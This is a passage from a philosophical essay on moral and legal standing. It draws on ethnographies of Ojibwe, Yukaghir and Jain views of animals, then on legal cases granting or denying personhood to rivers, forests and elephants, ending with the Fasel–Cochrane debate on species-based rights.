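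The Ojibwe also think people can be wrong about what a being is. A boy of about twelve said he had seen a Thunder Bird on the rocks during a storm, and his elders doubted him until a man who had dreamed of one confirmed his description. The elders would have had nothing to check if they had thought that treating something as a person makes it one. An outsider may still find the check weak, since the man and the boy had presumably heard the same stories. Hallowell's friends also warned him that a pleasant old man might be a sorcerer, and people believed that sorcerers could take the form of bears. If a being can deceive people about what it is, their recognition doesn't determine its nature. The Ojibwe case therefore gives little support to the view that recognition creates moral standing.

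They killed animals but also treated them with courtesy. In spring, hunters who found a bear in its den asked it to come out so that they could kill it, and apologised. A man named Birchstick told Hallowell that he had shot at a bear and missed. When it charged and reared up, he held it off with the butt of his gun and told it to go away if it wanted to live. The bear walked off, and he left it alone.

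Hunters also had to treat an animal's remains properly, for example by throwing its bones into the water. Otherwise the master of the species would take offence and send no more animals, and people might starve. Cruelty brought the same penalty, but killing for food or in self-defence did not. It is unclear to whom the hunter owes this care. He may be protecting his own food supply, or the duty may concern the animal but be owed to its master. Hallowell traced the duty to a principle of mutual obligation that also governed how people shared fish and meat. That makes it more than prudence, but it doesn't settle whether torturing a hare would wrong the hare itself.

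### The same soul in a different body

The French anthropologist Philippe Descola, whose definition of animism is influential, sorts outlooks by whether people think other beings share their interior, such as a soul, and whether they think other beings share their bodily substance (Swancutt 2019, *Animism*). Animists think other beings share their interior but not their bodily substance, which Descola sums up as "a continuity of souls and a discontinuity of bodies". He thinks the usual European and North American outlook, which he calls "naturalism", reverses this, so that humans and elk are made of the same stuff but only humans have a human kind of interior. Naturalism fits Descartes's view well but Singer's badly, because Singer thinks that a pig resembles us in both its body and its capacity to suffer.

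The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argues that in indigenous Amazonian thought, each kind of being sees itself as human, and its body determines how it sees everything else. He calls this perspectivism. In *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism* (1998), he gives the examples of jaguars, which see blood as manioc beer, and vultures, which see the maggots in rotting meat as grilled fish. He says that people mean this literally, as a description of what the animals perceive.

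The Yudjá of the Xingu river say that "animals are human to themselves." The anthropologist Tânia Stolze Lima, whose work Maciel (2024) discusses in *Amerindian perspectivism*, says it would be false to report this as a belief that animals are human. The difference matters for ethics because a hunter who accepts the Yudjá formulation can still see an ordinary animal in front of him and eat it, since its humanity is visible only from its own point of view.

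In Siberia, a wolverine dragged off an elk that the Danish anthropologist Rane Willerslev had shot, and Willerslev called it a thief. In *The Category of Person* (Willerslev, 2007), he reports that his companion Spiridon, an old Yukaghir hunter, replied that the wolverine sees the meat as a gift from the spirit-master who feeds all his children. In the wolverine's view, Spiridon said, the hunters do wrong when they try to kill it for stealing. Yukaghir hunters nevertheless kill wolverines whenever they get the chance.

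### How Yukaghir hunters kill a person

Willerslev spent a year as a full-time hunter with the Yukaghirs of Nelemnoye, a village on the upper Kolyma river. One elderly man told him that everything has a soul, even stones and skis, but that only things that move, grow and breathe are "people like us". In practice, hunters treated mainly elk, reindeer, bears, other large predators and a few birds such as the raven as persons. They hardly ever spoke of fish (which the villagers eat a good deal of), insects or plants as conscious, and thought of them as leading a rather mechanical existence.

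The hunters' high opinion of elk rests partly on observation. One told Willerslev that elk leave a place if the air smells of an abandoned oil barrel. In deep snow, elk take turns breaking the trail and don't let the weak fall behind. An elk exhausted by a predator often runs to a group of other elk, which scatter and confuse the tracks. Biologists could check these claims, though they might not agree that elk behave this way because they care about each other.

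A hunter draws an elk into the open by imitating how it moves, smells and sounds. Willerslev (2004), in *Not Animal, Not Not-Animal*, says this requires a "double perspective". If the hunter's intention to kill shows, the elk will run away or attack him, but if he gives himself up to the imitation, he risks turning into an elk.

An elderly hunter described how close he had come to this with reindeer. After following a herd for about six hours, he met an old man who left hoofprints and led him to a large camp. The people there grunted like reindeer and fed him moss, and he forgot his wife's name. He crept away after what felt like a week, but learned at home that he had been gone for more than a month. He concluded that the people had been reindeer, "and I should have killed them, but at the time I did not know." Although they had sheltered and fed him, he did not infer that hunting reindeer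 was wrong.

Hunters deceive their prey as well as disguising themselves. They speak of seducing the elk, whose spirit expects sexual pleasure and realises too late that they mean to kill the animal. Willerslev (2012) calls this a brutal murder in *Laughing at the Spirits in North Siberia*. The spirit will then want revenge, so the hunters try to blame somebody else. They bow to a dead bear, call it grandfather and tell it that a Russian killed it. They poke out its eyes while croaking like a raven, so that it will think a bird blinded it. Then they lay its bones on a raised platform, as the Yukaghirs used to do for an honoured relative.

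These lies have an economic logic. Among Yukaghirs, anyone who has more than he needs must give to those who ask, so a hungry hunter can demand animals from a spirit that owns plenty of them. Once he has the meat, the spirit can make a demand on him in return, which it does by sending sickness and death. The hunter says a Russian or a raven killed the bear so that he will not seem to have taken anything he owes for.

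Swancutt describes how hunters among the Eveny, another Siberian people, exploit the compassion they attribute to an animal's spirit. They use a child as bait because they expect the spirit to pity a hungry child and let the animal come close. Afterwards the hunter pleads with the spirit that the animal came of its own free will.

Hunters who lie to a dead bear or seduce an elk must think of the animal as somebody who could be fooled or offended. This recognition requires them to apologise, lie, share the meat and avoid bragging, but it doesn't stop them from shooting.

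Much of this looks like fear of retaliation, but there is some sign of conscience too. *Animist Hunting* (Holmberg, 2010), a review of Willerslev's book *Soul Hunters*, mentions a hunter who said that shooting an elk or a bear sometimes felt like shooting a human, and that he pushed the feeling away because otherwise he would "go mad from shame". But not all the hunters conclude that they should kill as little as possible. Holmberg reports a competing belief that killing releases animals' spirits and so increases the number of animals later. Hunters usually compromise by shooting whatever crosses their path until their luck seems abnormally good.

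### The Jain count of the senses

Jainism, an ancient Indian religion, also finds living souls almost everywhere, and draws a very different rule from it. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, a summary of Jain doctrine from the early centuries AD, ranks living beings by how many senses they have:

| Senses | Which senses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch | Plants, and beings whose bodies are earth, water, fire or air |
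| 2 | Touch, taste | Worms |
| 3 | Touch, taste, smell | Ants |
| 4 | Touch, taste, smell, sight | Bees |
| 5 | Touch, taste, smell, sight, hearing | Fish, birds, cattle, humans |

Jains hold that even the lowest beings can feel. The *Acaranga Sutra*, an older scripture, compares the beings in the earth to a blind man who is cut or struck, and teaches that digging hurts them although they don't show it. A researcher looking for markers of pain would have nothing to test here. Jains accept that such beings exist on the authority of teachers they believe were omniscient.

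The resulting rule is *ahimsa*, or non-injury. Jain monks and nuns carry a brush or whisk to clear small creatures out of the way, and they stop travelling in the rainy season, when the ground is full of living things. They may not dig or light fires. Lay people have to cook and eat plants, so their vow mainly protects beings with two or more senses. Many of them also refuse potatoes and onions because they believe a single root contains countless souls.

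Jains give two reasons for non-injury. The first is that other creatures, like us, want to live and dislike pain. The second is that violence binds karma, which Jains think of as a fine kind of matter, to the soul of whoever commits it and so delays that soul's liberation. The second reason resembles Kant's worry about the man who shoots his dog, because both concern the harm a violent person does to himself. The anthropologist Anne Vallely has contrasted orthodox Jains, who stress liberation, with Jains in North America, who talk more about compassion and ecology.

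Both the hunter and the monk expect to suffer for killing. A hunter who fears an angry spirit can tell the spirit that a raven did the killing, but a monk has no one to deceive, because in Jain teaching karma works without a judge. Part of the difference in their conduct comes from what they believe about punishment, and has little to do with how much life they recognise in an elk or an ant.

### One recognition, several rules

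Yukaghir hunters kill elk that they consider persons with morals, so recognising a being as a person is not enough to make people stop killing it. People can also refuse to kill a being without thinking of it as a person in the hunters' sense, as when Jain monks step around ants with which they could never bargain or exchange gifts.

The comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Someone who refused to kill animals on the upper Kolyma would soon have gone hungry, especially after 1993, when wages in Nelemnoye had almost stopped, whereas Jains live where other people's farms supply grain and lentils. The hunters also see an animal as a partner they deal with, while Jains see it as a creature that feels. A follower of Singer could say that only the Jains have noticed the fact that counts, though the hunters surely know that a wounded elk suffers.

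Another reading is that the hunters recognise the elk's claim but override it because they have to eat. The hunter who feared going mad from shame fits this reading. On this reading, recognising the elk's claim does mean accepting that killing it is a wrong, and the rituals help people live with having done it. The belief that killing releases spirits fits less well, since it makes killing seem almost helpful.

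A dispute about fish in the Yukon separates the two questions more clearly, because both sides are talking about the same animals. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy reports that many Kluane people object to catch-and-release fishing. Anglers think putting a fish back is kind. Their Kluane critics say that the fish has offered itself as food, and that playing with it and then refusing the offer is disrespectful. Both sides think people can treat a fish badly, but they disagree about whether people do so by killing it or by letting it go.

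### Do they believe it?

Willerslev once asked Spiridon, in the village, whether elk, bears and reindeer were persons. The old man looked insulted and said, "What do you take me for, a child?" Later they found a fresh elk track in the forest, and Willerslev said it wouldn't take long to run the animal down and kill it. Spiridon hit him hard with a ski pole. He explained that an elk might have heard and would warn the others.

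Willerslev takes this as evidence that animals move in and out of personhood depending on the situation. That would fit both the relational view and the idea that personhood is a practical stance, which hunters adopt in the forest because it makes them quiet and careful. But Spiridon's answer in the village is ambiguous. He may have meant that only a child would think an elk is a person, or that only a child would need to ask. Wittgenstein thought it odd to say that one believes a friend isn't an automaton, and Spiridon may have found the question about elk odd for a similar reason.

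The jokes are harder to interpret. While an elderly hunter was poking out a dead bear's eyes and croaking like a raven, his younger partner shouted, "Grandfather, don't be fooled, it is a man, Vasili Afanasivich, who killed you". Both men burst out laughing, then the older man told the younger to stop fooling around and build the platform for the bones. Another time, a hunting leader yelled, "Give me prey, you bitch!" while making an offering to his helping-spirit.

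Willerslev doesn't think the hunters doubt that spirits exist. On his account, they laugh because they know how much their respectful speeches differ from the tricks they actually play, and because people who took the spirits' authority too seriously would have to accept the spirits' demands. This is possible, and the hunters did finish the ritual, but plenty of people finish rituals they only half believe in. The hunters themselves explained little, though one said they were just having fun.

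Willerslev also admits that he left several such incidents out of his books because they threatened his aim of taking animism seriously. A philosopher who had read only *Soul Hunters* would therefore think Yukaghir ethics more solemn than they are.

### Who made the system?

The more systematic an account of an indigenous outlook is, the more of the system may come from the anthropologist. Hallowell acknowledged that the Ojibwe had not formulated their ideas about persons as a philosophy, and that he had inferred the theory from their grammar, myths and conduct. Viveiros de Castro built his model by generalising across many Amazonian peoples, and Willerslev finds it useful but too detached from what hunters do. Swancutt mentions another difficulty, from Casey High's work with the Waorani of Ecuador. Perspectivists tend to describe the predator's point of view as the human one, but the Waorani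 often see themselves as prey and think predators behave in an unhuman way. High suggests that missionaries may have changed the Waorani view.

Willerslev's own evidence has limits of the same kind. He says he got to know mostly male hunters and some older people, and few of the younger women or the teachers in the village. The hunter told the story of the reindeer camp as his own experience, but it is also a common myth, and two elders told Willerslev essentially the same story. Holmberg thinks Willerslev gives a poor explanation of the hunters' talk of seducing elk, because he ignores what hunting means to these men as men.

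Anthropology also influences the people it studies. Swancutt points out that people who have studied anthropology, or have known anthropologists for years, may describe their own world in anthropological terms. A later researcher can then hear her discipline's theory repeated and mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Outsiders' hopes and indigenous replies

These field studies may disappoint readers who are tired of arguments about capacities and hope that hunters have found a gentler way to live with animals. Anyone who draws on indigenous thought, as Cheney, Weston and Plumwood all did, may be tempted to keep the apology to the bear and leave out the lie about the Russian. Hallowell's Ojibwe were cautious and suspicious towards every kind of person, human or not, because they could never be sure who had the power to harm them.

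Indigenous people have made their own criticisms of how experts study nature. Rose (2013), in *Val Plumwood's Philosophical Animism*, quotes Steve Meredith, a Ngiyampaa elder from New South Wales, who complained that experts divide birds, plants and soil among themselves and look down on nature as if it were ants on the ground. He added that when you fall asleep, the ants crawl over you and "might be carrying out their research then, on you."

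In 2013 Vanessa Watts, a Mohawk and Anishinaabe scholar, objected to academics treating creation stories as myths that serve as a source of ideas about nature. One such story is that of Sky Woman, who fell from the sky and landed on a turtle's back. Watts says that this happened, and that land is alive and thinks. Her criticism applies to any philosopher who reports what the Ojibwe "believe" about stones without asking whether they might be right.

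She is right that the word "belief" can be a polite way of dismissing someone. But these accounts cannot all be literally true, because they conflict. Jains say that a fish has five senses and that catching it is a grave injury, while Yukaghir hunters say that fish lead a mechanical existence. We need evidence about fish to decide between these two views.

The Métis anthropologist Zoe Todd complained in 2016 that European scholars get credit for ideas that indigenous thinkers have long held, and seldom cite those thinkers. She described waiting in vain for the French philosopher Bruno Latour to mention them in a lecture on the climate. She also argued that scholars can't separate these ideas from the legal orders and land struggles they belong to. Whether scholars credit indigenous thinkers affects how far we can trust the scholars' descriptions, though it doesn't change what people owe to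 animals. An indigenous colleague, for example, might have asked Willerslev about the jokes long before he published them. Some communities have spoken for themselves, including the Māori of the Whanganui River, who call the river an ancestor and spent more than a century pressing their claims to it on the government of New Zealand.

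## Courts and statutes that grant standing to animals, rivers and mountains

The Whanganui tribes' dispute with the government ended in 2017, when Parliament made their river a legal person. A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court. It needn't have a mind, and companies are the usual example. If a bakery company doesn't pay for its flour, the miller can sue the company itself, and the company can sue him if the flour is mouldy. The company has these rights because they are useful to people, and nobody thinks it feels anything or that its owners wrong it by winding it up.

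Moral standing can exist without legal personhood. (Confusingly, lawyers use "standing" to mean the right to bring a case.) American courts once treated enslaved people as property, but that didn't make whipping them any less wrong. So a ruling that an elephant isn't a legal person doesn't show that the elephant lacks moral standing. Legal decisions are still worth studying here, because judges have to write down their reasons for connecting rights with minds, or for refusing to.

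### Stone's stream

In his 1972 article "Should Trees Have Standing?", the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. One of his examples was a polluted stream. Under the law at the time, a factory could usually pollute the stream unless someone with rights of their own objected, such as a farmer downstream. If the farmer was also polluting the stream, or accepted money not to object, the pollution continued. Even if the farmer sued and won, the court considered only the farmer's losses, and the farmer received the damages.

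Stone thought a stream would have rights of its own if somebody could sue in its name, the court counted the injury to the stream itself, and the remedy benefited the stream. A guardian would act for it, as one does for a person with severe dementia. To the objection that nobody knows what a stream wants, he replied that he could clearly tell when his lawn needed water because the grass turned dry and yellow, and that lawyers have less evidence when they claim to know what a company or a nation wants.

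This answers the practical objection well, but it doesn't show that a lawn that needs water has a claim on anyone. Stone didn't need to show that, since companies also have guardians of a sort.

Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that people resist giving rights to a thing until they can value it for itself, but find it hard to value it for itself while it has no rights. If he was right, a legislature might break this circle by granting the rights first. That same year, Justice William Douglas of the US Supreme Court cited Stone in a case about a ski resort that Disney planned in a Californian valley. Douglas wanted the valley to be able to sue, but he was in the minority.

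### The Whanganui River

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* is close to what Stone had in mind. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) calls it the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. But the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor notes that Colombia's Constitutional Court had recognised rights for the Atrato River a few months earlier.

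Section 12 of New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 recognises Te Awa Tupua, the river from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. In this section Parliament acknowledged what the tribes had said about the river long before the Act. Section 14 gives Te Awa Tupua a new status by declaring it a legal person. Neither section mentions feelings, and the river's legal personality doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks it has them.

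The Act rests instead on the relation between the river and its people. One of the values it lists is the saying "I am the River and the River is me", which Parliament explains as an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility *to* it. This wording describes a duty owed directly to the river. The 2014 deed of settlement between the government and the tribes, *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, describes these values as a natural law that binds the people and the river to each other.

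Coeckelbergh and Gunkel might welcome this as a relational account of standing, but the tribes don't think the river's claim came from their response to it. They first petitioned Parliament in the 1870s and complained for more than a century about how the Crown treated the river. That would have made little sense if they had thought the river was owed nothing until the Crown recognised it.

Two people act for the river. The tribes with interests in it nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. Their office, Te Pou Tupua, is to be the river's "human face". They speak for the river, look after the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, and take responsibility for the river's debts, though they aren't personally liable if they act in good faith. According to Whanganui District Council's *Te Awa Tupua*, the tribes received $80 million in redress under the settlement,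 and a further $30 million went into a fund for the river's health.

The guardians must promote the river's "health and well-being", which Parliament defined to include social, cultural, economic and environmental well-being. A critic like Basl would say that economic well-being belongs to the people on the banks, not to the river. The tribes could answer that he is assuming a division between river and people which they reject. That reply is fair as a statement of their outlook, but the guardians would still face a difficult decision if a new quarry would create jobs in the valley but wash silt into the river.

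The Act changes less than readers might expect from the word "person". Officials making decisions under certain other laws must "recognise and provide for" the river's status, and under some laws need only "have particular regard" to it, but they keep their discretion. Parliament also preserved existing private property rights and rights to water, so a power company with permission to divert water from the headwaters could continue to do so. Collins and Esterling object that the Act doesn't fully put right past wrongs, because it still excludes Māori ownership of fresh water. Their objection concerns what the Crown owes to people. The government may have found it easier to make the river a legal person than to grant the tribes ownership.

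In January 2025 Parliament passed a similar law for Taranaki, a volcano that local tribes also regard as an ancestor.

### Ecuador's constitution and a cloud forest

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole, which it also calls Pacha Mama, an Andean name often translated as Mother Earth. Nature has the right to have its existence respected and its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes maintained. There are no official guardians, and any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce these rights.

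In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court applied the constitutional rights of nature to Los Cedros, a cloud forest in the north-west where the state mining company had permission to explore for metals. Endangered animals live in the forest, including the brown-headed spider monkey. The judges accepted that the evidence about what mining would do was incomplete. They held that when an activity might drive species to extinction or destroy an ecosystem, the state must take precautions without waiting for certainty, and they cancelled the permits.

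This resembles Birch's advice about crabs, but Birch is unsure whether a crab feels the boiling water, while the judges were unsure how badly the mine might damage the forest. They didn't ask whether the forest would feel it. Biologists can help to assess the damage by counting monkeys and measuring silt in a stream, but those measurements don't explain why it is bad for the forest's own sake. The judges could rely on the constitution for that, which a philosopher can't do. They also found that the project violated local people's rights to water and to be consulted, so the ruling didn't rest on nature's rights alone.

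### Happy the elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has instead based its arguments on the minds of particular animals. Its best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. In 2018 the group sought to have her moved to a sanctuary through a writ of habeas corpus, a court order requiring a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. She lost by five votes to two in the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals (*In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*, 2022).

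The judges largely agreed about elephants' mental abilities. Experts had testified that elephants are self-aware, have long memories, solve problems and show empathy, and the majority called this "essentially undisputed". But Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotion do not determine whether it can use the writ of habeas corpus, which protects people "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law".

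One of her supporting arguments was that legal persons usually bear duties as well as rights, as companies do, whereas animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". Babies have no duties either, but the word "collectively" allows them to qualify as members of a species that can bear duties. Carl Cohen makes the same appeal to species. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that if rights came from a social contract, some members of a species couldn't sign it on behalf of the others. He thought we give rights to children and to profoundly disabled adults "simply because we, as a society, want to".

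This is hard to dispute as an account of legal rights, but it would be alarming as an account of what we owe to children, because a society might stop wanting to meet those obligations. McMahan made the same objection to Mulhall. But Wilson quoted Bentham's question about whether animals can suffer and answered, "They can and do," so his case didn't rest on what people happen to want.

The majority also feared the consequences of letting elephants use habeas corpus. The same right might then extend to dogs, pigs and chickens, many of which live in far closer confinement than Happy, and DiFiore foresaw a flood of petitions against farmers, pet owners and laboratories. A follower of Singer would probably agree that the argument for Happy also applies to chickens. The prospect of so many petitions is a serious reason for judges to be cautious, but it doesn't show that chickens have no claim.

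Wilson's strongest material was the history of the writ, which English and American judges had used to free enslaved people who were legally property and wives whose husbands had a legal right to confine them. One wife, Jane Taylor, passed letters through a hole in a boarded-up window after her husband had locked her in for three months. Judges also used the writ to move children from one parent to the other, which weakens the majority's point that Happy sought a transfer rather than freedom.

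The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Wilson also warned against equating their suffering with an animal's. He had particular reason to, because in 1906 the same zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house. Wilson used the history of slavery only to show that a being's status as property had not stopped judges from granting the writ.

DiFiore answered that the writ had helped human beings even when their rights "had not yet been properly acknowledged" by law. She therefore allowed that a human's right could exist before the law acknowledged it, but she looked for the elephant's right only in existing law and found none. The evidence about Happy's mind could have mattered only if she had reasoned the same way about the elephant as about humans. The majority treated humans differently because they are human, even though the dispute was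 about whether the right depended on being human.

Wilson wouldn't have released Happy on that evidence either. In 2006 she had appeared to recognise herself in a mirror, which few animals do. He thought such findings justified a hearing, where a judge would weigh her interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. The experts had described elephants in general and hadn't commented on Happy's own circumstances, and the zoo's chief veterinarian said that a move would cause her substantial stress. Proof that elephants are self-aware couldn't have settled whether to move her. LAist's *Happy the elephant is not a person, a court rules* reported that the other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, agreed with Wilson that being an animal didn't prevent Happy from having legal rights.

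Both sides accepted that New York law already protects animals. Wilson traced how the reasons for this protection changed. Under the state's first cruelty statute, from 1828, courts mostly punished cruelty because it damaged somebody's property or upset onlookers, so the duty was indirect, as it is in Kant's account. After the Civil War, judges began to treat the animal's own suffering as the wrong. The majority, too, described animals as "sentient beings" whom people must treat with dignity and respect. Its ruling denied Happy one legal remedy but left her moral standing largely unchanged.

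### Five elephants in Colorado

The group tried again on behalf of Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Seven biologists wrote in evidence that elephants have nearly as many neurons in the cortex as humans, use up to 47 types of call and more than 300 gestures and postures, and walk tens of kilometres a day in the wild. One added that captivity often damages elephants' brains.

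In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court voted six to none to uphold the dismissal of a habeas case brought on behalf of elephants. When deciding whether to dismiss it, the trial judge had to assume that the claims about the elephants were true, and he accepted that, if they were, the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But Colorado's habeas statute applies to "any person", and the justices held that this excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be".

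The justices' reading of "person" was less simple than they suggested. The state's general definition covers companies, trusts and any "other legal entity", so it doesn't by itself limit the word to human beings, and the justices turned to dictionaries to do that. Their argument from legislative intent was better, because the legislature would surely have said so if it had meant to let elephants sue.

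An inner life was neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood in these cases. Parliament made the river a person without evidence of a mind, and the courts refused to recognise the elephants as persons, although nobody seriously disputed that they had minds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a parliament can create a legal person when it likes, and most judges think they can't. Both American courts told the campaigners to go to the legislature.

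Some judges elsewhere have gone further. Wilson cited an Argentine judge who ordered a zoo in 2016 to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil. He also cited a Colombian ruling in favour of a bear, without mentioning that other judges had overturned it.

### Sentience without personhood

Legislators can also recognise that an animal has an inner life without giving the animal rights. The British Parliament did this in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act covers all vertebrates other than humans, as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives, which were included after the review by Birch and colleagues. Ministers can add other invertebrates.

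The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can examine a government policy and report on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to its possible bad effects on animals "as sentient beings". The responsible minister then has three months to respond to Parliament. If the government plans a new fishing policy, for instance, the committee can report that nobody considered how the crabs would die. The minister can respond that he has now considered this and still puts low crab prices first.

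The Act doesn't make it a crime to boil a crab alive or place any duty on cooks, and nobody can sue on the crab's behalf. This is partly why Welsh restaurants could go on boiling lobsters after 2022. Parliament gave ministers a reason to consider the animals but didn't decide how strong that reason is. A duty to consider them may still have some effect, because a minister who has to defend a policy in public may prefer to change it beforehand.

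### Refusals in advance

Some American states have moved to prevent lawsuits on behalf of nature. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted a bill of rights for Lake Erie, where pollution from farm run-off had once left people unable to drink their tap water. The state legislature barred such lawsuits the same year, and in 2020 a federal judge struck down the Toledo measure as too vague.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah treat companies as legal persons but have passed laws that deny this status to animals and features of the environment. Idaho's 2022 law also covers inanimate objects and artificial intelligence. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for any of these, and adds plants, the weather and astronomical objects.

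A legislature has sensible reasons to keep such decisions to itself. If a chatbot were a legal person, for example, the company that built it might try to make the chatbot liable for its own mistakes. But these laws apply whatever anyone discovers about a being's inner life, so an animal that met all eight criteria in the British review would be treated the same as a cloud. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would even declare AI systems "nonsentient" by law. Legislators can't settle whether a machine feels anything by voting on it, the way they can decide whether it may own a house.

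### Rights by species

Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge, wants to give animals fundamental legal rights without assessing each animal's capacities. In *More Equal Than Others* (2024), he contrasts two views of who should have such rights. "Meritocrats" give them to individuals according to their capacities, which puts the rights of humans with limited capacities at risk. "Aristocrats" give them equally to all humans and only to humans, although many animals have similar interests. Fasel's compromise, the Species Membership Approach, gives rights to all members of a chosen species because they belong to it. A legislature would choose the species by merit (what its members are typically capable of) and feasibility (how easily the law could be passed).

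Under such a law, Happy would have had her rights because she was an elephant, and courts would not have had to consider how she behaved in front of a mirror. This would answer DiFiore's complaint that judges had no clear standard for deciding which animals qualify. *Humans and the Rights of Other Animals*, a response to the book, supports the approach but asks who decides where a species ends and how the law would separate wild animals from domesticated ones.

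The main rival view comes from the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who would give equal basic rights to every sentient individual. He objects in *In defence of sentient rights* (2026) that species is a biological label with no more moral importance than eye colour. If belonging to the human species were enough, an embryo would have full rights, while an animal with a rich mental life might have none. He also denies that rights based on sentience would force judges to test individuals. Welfare laws such as the British Act already list the animals that count as sentient, and judges can rely on those lists.

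In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2026) replies that sentience-based theories won't satisfy people who care about human rights, because they leave out some human beings, their defenders haven't shown that sentience is something one simply has or lacks, and they tie an individual's rights to its own properties.

Cochrane admits that people who have permanently lost all consciousness would have no fundamental rights. He says there are very few such people, and that their families' interests and wider social values would still protect them. This is the kind of indirect protection Kant offered dogs. It will make many readers uneasy, though it is less troubling when the individual can no longer be hurt.

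The second dispute is about whether sentience can support *equal* rights. Fasel compares sentience to a dimmer switch, since a gorilla probably experiences more than a goldfish. Cochrane answers that a dimmed light is still either on or off. He accepts that the gorilla may have a stronger interest in staying alive, but thinks both have a life that can go well or badly for them, which is enough for equal worth. If that argument fails, he would set a threshold and treat every creature above it as equal. In *More Equal Than Others*, a short 2025 reply with the same title as the book, Fasel says Cochrane could stipulate a sharp line, but would then be doing much the same thing as Fasel does with species.

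Cochrane's best objection to granting rights by species is that the animals that most need protection would get it last. People would find it easiest to grant rights to chimpanzees and elephants, which they already like, and hardest to grant them to chickens and pigs, which they eat. Cochrane thinks a law based on species also gives people a ready excuse to stop at apes, since chickens are a different species, though supporters might hope that rights for one would lead to rights for the other.

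Fasel agrees that this is a risk, but he points to octopuses, which are very unlike us and might still do well on both tests, since they are sentient and few people have much to lose by protecting them. The example shows that an animal needn't resemble us to qualify, but it helps him less than he thinks, because profitable animals would still be excluded. The feasibility test would exclude octopuses too if octopus farming became a large industry.

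The two proposals are closer as laws than as moral theories. Sutherland (2026), in *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*, reads Fasel's approach as a form of legal pragmatism, and Fasel himself offers it as a practical solution. Species is a convenient category for a statute, just as a fixed voting age saves officials from testing each voter's judgement. But we chose the voting age because of what people can usually do by then, and under Fasel's criterion of merit legislators must likewise consider what elephants or octopuses can feel and want, a part of his test that chickens would already pass.
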